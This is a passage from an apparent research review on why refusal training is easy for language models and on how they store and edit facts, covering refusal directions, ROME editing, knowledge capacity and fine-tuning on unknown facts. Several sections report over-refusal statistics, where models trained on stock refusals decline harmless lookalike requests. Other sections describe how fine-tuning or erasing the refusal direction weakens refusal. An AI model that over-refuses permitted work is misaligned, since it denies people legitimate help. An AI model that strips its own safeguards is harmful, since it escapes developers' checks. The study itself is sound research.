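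This directly supports step 2, but the set-up favours a compact result because every unsafe input called for the same one-token reply, whereas real refusals vary in wording and grounds. Jain and colleagues did find similar clustering when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. But that comparison covers all the training between the two versions, including general instruction training, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

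Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken refusal, and Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that the geometry of refusal shifts when this happens. They started from a cone of refusal directions in the original model and followed it through further training. Activations for harmful requests extended less and less into the original cone, and a new cone extracted from the retrained model had rotated away from the old one. They measured this rotation on a scale from 0, where the two sets of directions span the same subspace, to 1, where they are perpendicular. For a single direction, the measure is one minus the absolute value of the cosine between the old and new directions.

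Their remedy penalises learned changes to activations within the refusal subspace but leaves all other dimensions unconstrained for learning the new task. Models trained this way kept refusal close to its original level and performed competitively on the new tasks. If refusal had relied mainly on something outside those few dimensions, protecting them should have helped much less. The result is therefore good evidence about where refusal is located in a trained model, but it doesn't show how many examples the model needed to learn it.

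### A few hundred examples

The standard evidence on how many examples are needed comes from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixture.

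When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the training mixture, reduced harmfulness, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The researchers measured harmfulness with a model they had trained for the purpose and with OpenAI's moderation tool, and they describe both as imperfect.

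All this training used rank-4 updates to two attention matrices in each layer of the LLaMA models. For the 7B model, that is about 2.1 million trainable parameters, or 0.03% of its weights. So a low-rank update is enough to teach refusal. But the same update also taught the model to follow instructions in general, which nobody thinks depends on a single direction, so its success is weak evidence of anything specific to refusal. The small number of examples is also weak evidence, because Bianchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small, high-quality data set produced a capable instruction-following model.

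The wording of the training examples also mattered. Models trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. At least some of what the models learned was tied to the form of the request, because phrasing should have made little difference if fine-tuning had only connected an existing concept of harm to a refusal.

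### Over-refusal as the cost

Training on more safety examples also led to over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. They suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests like these. If so, the model had mostly seen "kill" in requests that were refused.

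Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of the problem to the replies. They fine-tuned four newer base models, using low-rank updates, on 256 examples from the same safety collection and 1,024 general instructions. A typical safety reply begins with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then gives a reason. They kept the requests fixed and removed, moved or replaced the stock refusal in the replies.

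| Safety replies used for Llama-3.1 8B | Harmful requests answered (two test sets) | Harmless lookalikes answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |
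| Two reason-only examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 6%, 6% | 81%, 84% |

*Results from Kim and Kim. An ideal model would answer 0% of the harmful requests and 100% of the harmless ones.*

Removing the stock refusal let the model answer many more of the harmless requests but made it slightly less safe. The other models showed the same pattern. On four further sets of adversarially worded requests, the models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on full refusals.

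In the row with "Thank you for asking!", the phrase did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it refuses nothing. The problem seems to be that every safety reply opens with the same words. A model can then handle much of the task by predicting whether that opening comes next, and a single alarming word in the request is often enough to predict it. Kim and Kim examined which words most affected the first token of the reply. For the model trained on reasons alone, meaningful parts of the request had the most effect in 78 of 79 cases. For the model trained on full refusals, they did so in only 7 of 79, while a risky word had the most effect in 48.

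In another experiment, they put a stock refusal only before replies to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. The results for the other four words are less clear. For example, compliance with harmless requests about money fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen. That six-point difference is only three requests, since each test had 50.

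When Joad and colleagues steered their models, refusal and over-refusal rose almost in step, but training with different replies reduced over-refusal much more than refusal. In the table, the best fine-tuned model answered 31 to 41 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the model trained on full refusals, and only two to three points more of the harmful ones. Good safety training must therefore match refusals more closely to the requests that warrant them, which takes more than moving every request along one direction. A small rank-one count does not guarantee a closer match.

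A model that refuses everything is trivial to train and rates as the safest by the usual measure. Training a model to refuse selectively is harder, and developers have not fully managed it. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compare leading models on biology prompts written in sets of three, in which the task stays the same and only the biological risk varies. They argue that ranking models by overall refusal rate is misleading. They also include prompts that a model should refuse, to check whether it refuses at all.

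### Refusal before fine-tuning

A rival explanation for the speed of refusal training, which does not rely on directions, is that fine-tuning only has to make an existing response more reliable. Pre-training on human writing already gives a model a concept of harm and many examples of people declining to take part in it. The correct label is also largely the same for every model, since a model should not help with a burglary whatever else it knows.

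If this is right, base models should show some selective refusal before any safety training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%, so fine-tuning nearly doubled the rate of a behaviour that was already present and fairly selective.

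The base versions of Qwen and Gemma also had the refusal direction. Adding the chat model's direction to the base model's activations made the base model refuse most harmful requests and many harmless ones. Erasing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. In these two models, fine-tuning appears to have strengthened a mechanism formed during pre-training.

These two base models may have had a good deal of what amounts to safety training during pre-training. ChatGPT's refusals may have contaminated their data, since the web was full of them by the time the models were trained. Commenters on the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pre-training data, and that Qwen's developers had used synthetic text and instruction data for the next generation of their models, and perhaps for this one.

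LLaMA 1 mostly avoids this problem because its web data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version, Vicuna. Steering could induce refusals, though these were often statements that the model didn't understand or wasn't capable. Erasing the direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing, although the method worked on Vicuna with the direction found in that model.

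A follow-up check used Pythia 12B, a base model whose public training data also predate ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%, but in many of these replies it again said that it lacked the ability to do the task. There is no matching figure for harmless requests, so the 100% rate is little evidence of whether Pythia could tell the two apart. Base models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and Kissane and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the exact rates.

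Kim and Kim provide stronger evidence that fine-tuning is not essential. Instead of training Llama-3.1 8B, they put five worked examples in its prompt, two of which dealt with unsafe requests. The model then answered only 6% of harmful requests but more than 80% of the harmless lookalikes (last row of the table), making it more selective than any of the fine-tuned versions. Two examples can show a model what sort of reply to give but are too few to teach it what harm is, so the model must already have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

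An opening that doesn't mention safety can be enough to make a base model refuse unsafe requests. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started the replies of the base model Olmo-3 7B with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". The model then reasoned about the request and refused selectively, much like its fine-tuned versions, and only 0.2% of its replies to unsafe prompts were harmful. Other openings made it refuse indiscriminately or comply. The experiment shows that a model can have the capacity to refuse without using it by default. Because Olmo's training data include machine-written reasoning, the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from ordinary human text alone.

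If so, safety training might need to change little beyond how a reply begins. This fits a finding by Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, that safety training can concentrate its changes in the first few tokens of the output. It would also explain why the stock opening had such a large effect in Kim and Kim's experiments.

### Which experiments separate the two explanations

A low-rank update should work if one direction controls refusal, but it should work equally well if pre-training has already taught the model most of what refusal requires. Training with such updates therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Nor does the fact that Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples. RefusalGuard's results are about maintaining refusal, and they are consistent with both explanations.

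The experiments without fine-tuning distinguish between the two explanations to some extent. Two examples in a prompt or a fixed opening can produce selective refusal without changing any weights, so the small size of a weight change cannot explain why it was easy to produce in those cases. The refusal direction may still carry the behaviour there, as it does in the Qwen and Gemma base models. But then pre-training also supplied the direction, and the two explanations are largely the same.

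LLaMA 1 does not fit the geometric account well. The base model refused without clearly depending on one direction, and the dependence appeared in the chat version. This suggests that refusal training created the single direction, in which case the direction could hardly explain why the training was easy. But this is only one model, and a rather incoherent one, so the method may have failed to find the right direction.

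Jain and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language suggests the opposite. The researchers invented its "unsafe" combinations, so the model could not have learned a concept of harm in pre-training, although it did learn the grammar they used to define those combinations. The change in the weights was still concentrated in a few directions. A uniform reply may be enough to concentrate the change in this way, whatever category triggers the reply. Kim and Kim's experiment with chosen words suggests that few examples are needed, because about 51 stock refusals were enough to make a model more cautious about a word like "shoot" in contexts unrelated to harm. A model can quickly learn a crude trigger without using any concept of harm, and it will then probably over-refuse.

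No experiment here directly tests the part of the rival explanation that concerns labels, but the history of the data supports it. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe replies in 2023 without regard to what the trained models knew. The replies worked for three base models at the time, and three years later Kim and Kim reused a sample, with the replies edited, on four others. A similar set of "I don't know" answers would not transfer this way, because the right label depends on what each model knows.

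An experiment to settle the matter would have to fix the reply, the number of examples and the rank of the update, and vary only whether the model already recognised the category it was supposed to refuse. Comparing refusal with abstention, where a model declines because it doesn't know the answer, is a partial substitute. Ferrando and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names in a base model, so pre-training supplies at least some of the detection for missing knowledge, as it does for harm. If a direction also controlled the declining part of abstention, refusal and abstention would not differ very sharply in their geometry or in whether the model already had the relevant concept, and the labels would have to explain much more of the difference.

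## Studies of where facts are stored: localisation, editing and capacity

Step 3 of the argument is that factual knowledge is spread across a model's weights. This could mean that recalling a single fact takes many weights in several parts of the network, or that each weight helps to recall many facts. It could also mean only that a model stores so many facts that together they take up a large share of its weights. Knowledge might be spread out in one of these senses but not in another.

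### From a name to an answer

Most studies of factual recall use short statements with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple". Researchers give the model the subject and relation, then examine how it produces the answer.

An influential early account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers are the MLP parts of a transformer, and they hold about two thirds of its weights. Each consists of two matrices, which can be read as a list of keys $k_i$ and a list of values $v_i$:

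$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. Each pair, which the researchers call a memory, therefore adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to how well the activation $x$ matches its key. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories in each layer, and asked graduate students to look at the texts that most strongly activated 160 of the keys. The students found a recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows or phrases that end with a time range.

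But a single memory rarely determined the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word in the layer's combined output was not the top word for any single memory in it. More recent work still treats these layers as memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the finding in its title, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) adds that models represent far more features than they have neurons. The stored associations therefore link directions in activation space that each involve many neurons, so a single weight contributes to many facts.

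To recall facts about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a model first has to combine the parts of his name, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies him. It can do so at the name's last token, the only one in the name that can draw on all the others, because a token cannot attend to later ones. MLP layers then add stored information about him, such as his sport and his team.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested this account on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. They converted the activation at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, and measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The share rose through the layers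 to nearly 50%. Averaging the starting vectors of a name's tokens in GPT-2 gave only 4.1%, so the layers must have supplied most of the information. Early MLP layers contributed the most.

This enrichment happens before the model processes the relation in the question. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention heads bring over the matching answer from the subject. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in somewhat earlier layers. Attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of the predictions. Many of these heads encoded subject-answer pairs in their own weights, so they stored facts as well as moving them.

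Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the last stage is less selective than this suggests. They studied Pythia 2.8B on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attended to the subject and promoted words connected with it, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to the relation and promoted countries in general, including "Italy" and "Spain". A third group did both, and the MLP layers also promoted words that suited the relation. If the subject heads gave two points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads gave two each to "Italy" and "Spain", "Italy" would win with four even though neither group singled it out. The subject heads were active whatever the question was, and one still promoted "basketball" on a prompt about which country Michael Jordan was from.

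The location of these steps varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and confirmed that early MLP layers are important in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for this difference is mixed, because restoring the output of those attention layers in a disrupted model had a large effect, but cutting them out in a related test had little. The researchers needed a stronger intervention to get consistent results. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a theoretical reason to expect such variation. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, and can trade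 one off against the other.

Recalling one fact therefore involves several layers and both main parts of the network. Refusing a request also involves many components, so the number of components does not distinguish the two behaviours.

### Changing a single fact

A developer can change one fact with an intervention as small as those used on refusal. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to find where a fact is stored, using a method called causal tracing. They ran a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and in the second they added noise to the name so that the model usually lost the answer, "Seattle". In the third run they kept the noise but restored one internal activation from the first. The effect of that activation is the resulting gain in the probability of the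 right answer:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points at layer 15, almost half the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points on average, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6.

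They then developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one MLP matrix $W$ as a store of keys and values. The key $k_*$ is the average activation that the subject produces inside the MLP, measured after various random openings. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, and an optimisation procedure finds it without changing any weights. A single rank-one change then links the two:

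$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is used to limit how much the edit changes the outputs for those keys.

A small example shows why some disturbance remains. Suppose $C$ has no effect, the edited subject has the key $(1, 0)$, and the edit has to add $(3, 4)$ to its output. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$ is unaffected. A subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with the edited one, so its output shifts by $(1.8, 2.4)$.

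Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, because a model can't already have learned them as facts. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician who collaborated with Joseph Lister, but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

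Each edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model outputs about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit. An edited model also invents plausible details to go with the new fact, as it did with Lister.

A successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited matrix. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J could complete. If editing works by changing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing finds that fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME achieved average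 scores above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Many facts seemed to be concentrated outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to the usual layers still worked.

Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override information accumulated in other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that it is surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually does serious damage.

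Controlling an output does not show how the model represents what lies behind it. This is true of facts as well as refusal, so the ease of editing one fact is no evidence that it is stored compactly. But it does undermine any version of the argument that relies on low-rank changes being able to control refusal but not facts. ROME changes one matrix, while erasing the refusal direction through the weights requires a rank-one change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so by this count a single fact is easier to change than refusal.

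### Two bits per parameter

The case for step 3 is much stronger for the total number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store by training models from scratch on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

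Because the researchers chose these details at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so choosing one of 200 cities takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers. The employer determined the place of work, so that detail added nothing. Apart from the name and pronoun, each person therefore required

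$$\log_2 67{,}200 + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 \approx 46.6 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing one person's details doesn't help with the next, so 20 million people (the largest number in these experiments) require about 930 million bits. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored, and divided this by its number of parameters, or trainable weights. The result was consistently about 2 bits per parameter across models of different sizes and shapes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this gives

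$$7 \times 10^9 \text{ parameters} \times 2 \text{ bits per parameter} = 14 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

That would be enough for the details of about 300 million such people. The researchers believe it also exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but this is a rough guess about the content of some 20 billion words.

The law is also evidence of how densely models pack facts. When each weight was rounded to 8 bits, models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so these facts took up a quarter of the available storage. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the knowledge must be stored compactly across all the layers, because an eighth or a tenth of the network could not have held that much. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models with no MLP layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, which fits the theoretical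 result that attention weights can store facts.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is close to a best case. To reach it, a model had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training, and with 100 exposures it stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, a model with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored about one twentieth as much useful knowledge as one trained without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Ordinary pre-training data contain many rare facts and a lot of unhelpful text, so a real 7-billion-parameter model probably holds far less than 14 billion bits of facts.

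Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter when they trained GPT-style models on uniformly random data. This counts anything a model has memorised about its data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li studied facts that a model can use to answer questions. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that both figures apply to sufficiently trained models at specific data sizes. It reports that the smallest width a transformer needed to memorise all its data grew only logarithmically with the amount of data. This is slower than a constant number of bits per parameter would imply, so neither figure should be extended far beyond the sizes tested.

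Estimates for real facts also vary widely. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, after 100 passes through the data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that 7 billion parameters could hold all of Wikipedia and more. The amount of training probably explains some of the gap.

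The argument depends more on storage growing with the number of facts than on the exact rate. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves a version of this for one type of transformer block, in which storing $F$ facts takes on the order of $F \log F$ MLP parameters. Going from a thousand facts to a million multiplies $F \log F$ by 2,000. Step 3 therefore holds for the store as a whole, even though developers can change any single fact with little effort.

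### One policy and many facts

Each new person adds another 46.6 bits to what a model has to store, however many people it already holds. By contrast, a model that has learned to decline help with burglary doesn't need to store anything more to refuse a new way of asking, as long as it recognises what the request is for. One policy can cover many requests because they share a purpose, whereas each person's birthplace has to be stored separately.

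The difference also shows when researchers remove parts of a model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked components of the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error on its training data rises when a component changes. They then removed the components with low curvature, where changes have little effect on average. The models consistently got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but they could still find facts in a text they were given, and their logical reasoning survived. Merullo and colleagues conclude that facts and arithmetic rely on idiosyncratic structures with narrow uses. This is what we would expect if facts are stored as many separate associations, though it is odd that arithmetic, which has general rules, was affected too.

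A low-rank update probably has room for a fair number of facts, though it can't hold everything a model learns in pre-training. At 2 bits each, the 2.1 million parameters that Bianchi and colleagues trained in LLaMA 7B could hold the details of some 90,000 invented people. The true figure might be much lower, because the update works through a frozen network that limits what it can change. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), a study of these updates, notes that nobody had previously measured whether they store as much per parameter as a full model.

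The contrast between one policy and many facts leaves out the information about harm that a model must also store. It also doesn't separate refusal from abstention, which might take very little storage if the model has a general signal that a name is unfamiliar. Even without such a signal, storing a separate yes-or-no mark for each of the 300 million people would take 300 million bits, about 2% of the 14 billion needed for the facts themselves. A large store of facts therefore doesn't require a similarly large record of its limits.

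### How many edits a model tolerates

If facts are separate associations in shared weights, one edit should usually do little harm, but the side effects should accumulate over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports this pattern in models that were edited repeatedly. The models at first slowly lost earlier edits and some of their skill at other tasks. They then broke down abruptly and could no longer recall edited facts, perform tasks or accept new edits.

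Occasionally a single edit breaks a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used ROME to change a model's location for China to Antarctica, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 50-fold. This is little evidence of how facts are stored, because it results from a known flaw in ROME that occurs when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. The denominator in the edit formula and the size of the resulting weight change were then both abnormal by three orders of magnitude.

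The number of edits a model can take depends heavily on the editing method. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once, up to 10,000 according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). Edits made one after another, or in successive batches, are harder to sustain. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which edited medical facts, compared MEMIT with AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge. Both methods also appear in Anand's *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) and in *MEMOIR* (2025), which introduces a method meant to overwrite as little as possible. *ManiEdit* (2026) addresses the harder task of inserting facts from free text.

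| Method and model | Edits | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, LLaMA 8B | 50 | General test score fell from 79.2% to 26.2% | *Beyond Memorization* |
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA 8B | 100 | Same test fell from 79.2% to 78.5% | *Beyond Memorization* |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | Knowledge test fell from 62.8% to 60.5% | Anand |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | Same test fell from 62.8% to 27.5%, near chance | Anand |
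| AnyEdit and RECT, Qwen2.5 7B | 100 (free text) | Near zero on three language tests | *ManiEdit* |
| ManiEdit, Qwen2.5 7B | 500 (free text) | Within 1–2% of the original on the same tests | *ManiEdit* |
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 | 7,000 | Overall editing score of 0.01 out of 1 | *MEMOIR* |
| MEMOIR, LLaMA-3 | 15,000 | Overall editing score of 0.88 out of 1 | *MEMOIR* |

*The results come from different tests and are not directly comparable.*

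MEMIT ruined one model after 50 edits but barely affected another after 1,000, while AlphaEdit did well after 100 edits but failed after 1,000. In Anand's tests, MEMIT also reduced a Mistral model's performance to chance. The number of facts edited can't by itself explain such uneven results.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer a better explanation of the collapse. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and found that a model's general abilities depend mainly on the strongest ones. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these pieces, and the collapse followed closely. Protecting them largely preserved the models' general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. The collapse therefore comes mostly from damage to structures that many tasks share, and much less from a lack of capacity. *UltraEdit*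 (2025) claims stable editing of up to 2 million facts, but its tests of the edited models did not extend to that scale.

Some evidence suggests that overlap between facts also matters. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives mathematically that the interference from an edit depends on how much the stored facts overlap, and finds such overlap in every model it examines. It concludes that overlap is the fundamental reason for failure after many edits. The protected runs of 20,000 edits suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

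All these experiments are a harsh test of the idea that facts are separate associations. Many of the edits insert falsehoods that conflict with what the model has learned, and pre-training adds far more facts without any collapse. Still, the experiments show that facts are not separate enough for an editor to write thousands of them into the weights without precautions.

Edits that appear harmless can still damage a model. Anand asked edited models about facts that nobody had edited, gave them passages that contradicted the answers they remembered, and measured which answer they favoured. One set of 1,000 edits, made with cautious low-rank fine-tuning, left Qwen2.5 7B's score on the knowledge test unchanged at 62.75%, but made the model's confidence a much poorer guide to which of its decisions were right. By Anand's measure, this harm was about 20 times that caused by random changes of the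 same size.

A separate analysis examined MEMIT edits that had changed five layers. No single layer's changes had much effect alone, but undoing any one layer's changes removed about half of the harm. The size of the harm varied threefold between runs on a Mistral model. Perplexity in the Qwen model had tripled, so the edits were more harmful than the unchanged score suggests. Still, the edits worsened the model's judgement about unedited facts, which threatens abstention more directly than the number of facts a model holds does.

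## Controlled experiments: fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Anand's edits changed facts by rewriting chosen parts of the weights, but developers more often fine-tune a model on example answers, some of which contain facts it never learned in pre-training. Step 4 of the argument is that such examples make a model fabricate more. The main evidence comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaLM 2-S many times and varied little except the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data.

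### Four degrees of knowledge

The facts came from Wikidata, in the form of short questions such as "Where was [person] born?" The model had to answer without consulting any documents. The researchers trained and tested it on 12 relations, such as place of birth, and kept seven others, including authorship and ownership, for a further test. No name or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so fine-tuning could not supply the test answers directly.

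They sample the base model repeatedly on every question to estimate how often its top answer is right and how often a sampled answer is right. They use these two estimates to define four categories.

| Category | Top answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| Partly known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
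| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

*Categories defined by Gekhman and colleagues, with their names put into plain words.*

The capital of Toledo District was partly known, because the model's top answer was sometimes Belmopan and sometimes the correct answer, Punta Gorda. Scott McGrew's occupation was only weakly known. The top answers included "film director" and "actor", and the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the random samples. The classification seems reliable for unknown facts, since no model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, even after long fine-tuning.

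### Slow to learn, then harmful

Every training set contained 6,142 questions with the same mix of relations. The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then it reproduced all the training answers, which they call convergence. They also recorded results at early stopping, the epoch when the model was most accurate on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten epochs.

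Models trained on more unknown facts had lower test accuracy at every stage. Because the total number of examples was fixed, these models also trained on fewer known facts, which could have caused the drop. To check, the researchers removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. This made almost no difference at early stopping, but at convergence the models trained with the unknown examples did much worse than those trained without them, so the unknown examples themselves were harmful.

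The model learned known examples much faster than unknown ones, which explains the timing. At early stopping, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it gradually learned the rest. The researchers also trained models on one category at a time, and the effect was most extreme in these models.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, convergence | Reliably known test questions, convergence |
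|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

*Test accuracy reported by Gekhman and colleagues.*

At early stopping, the model trained only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of the reliably known questions right. By convergence it had lost about two fifths of them.

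Partly known facts made the best training material. Training on them instead of reliably known facts raised accuracy on partly known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% at early stopping, and lowered it by only 0.3 points on reliably known ones. A plausible reason is that a model needs practice retrieving facts it holds insecurely, and questions it always gets right don't give it that practice.

Even fine-tuning on partly known facts can weaken a model's existing knowledge. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, sorted about 169,000 questions into the same categories and fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama-3 8B on the partly known ones. Afterwards, 21% of the facts that Qwen2 had reliably known had dropped to a lower category, as had 14% in Llama-3. Some facts change category by chance between tests, but Li and colleagues retested the model without fine-tuning it and concluded that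 fine-tuning accounted for a significant part of the change.

### The regression

To summarise all their runs, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which predicts test accuracy from how many examples of each kind a model has learned so far:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts include only examples whose answers the model now reproduces. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

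Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Suppose that at an early stage the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones. These make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set, so

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8$$

Once the model has learned everything, both fractions are 0.5, and

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

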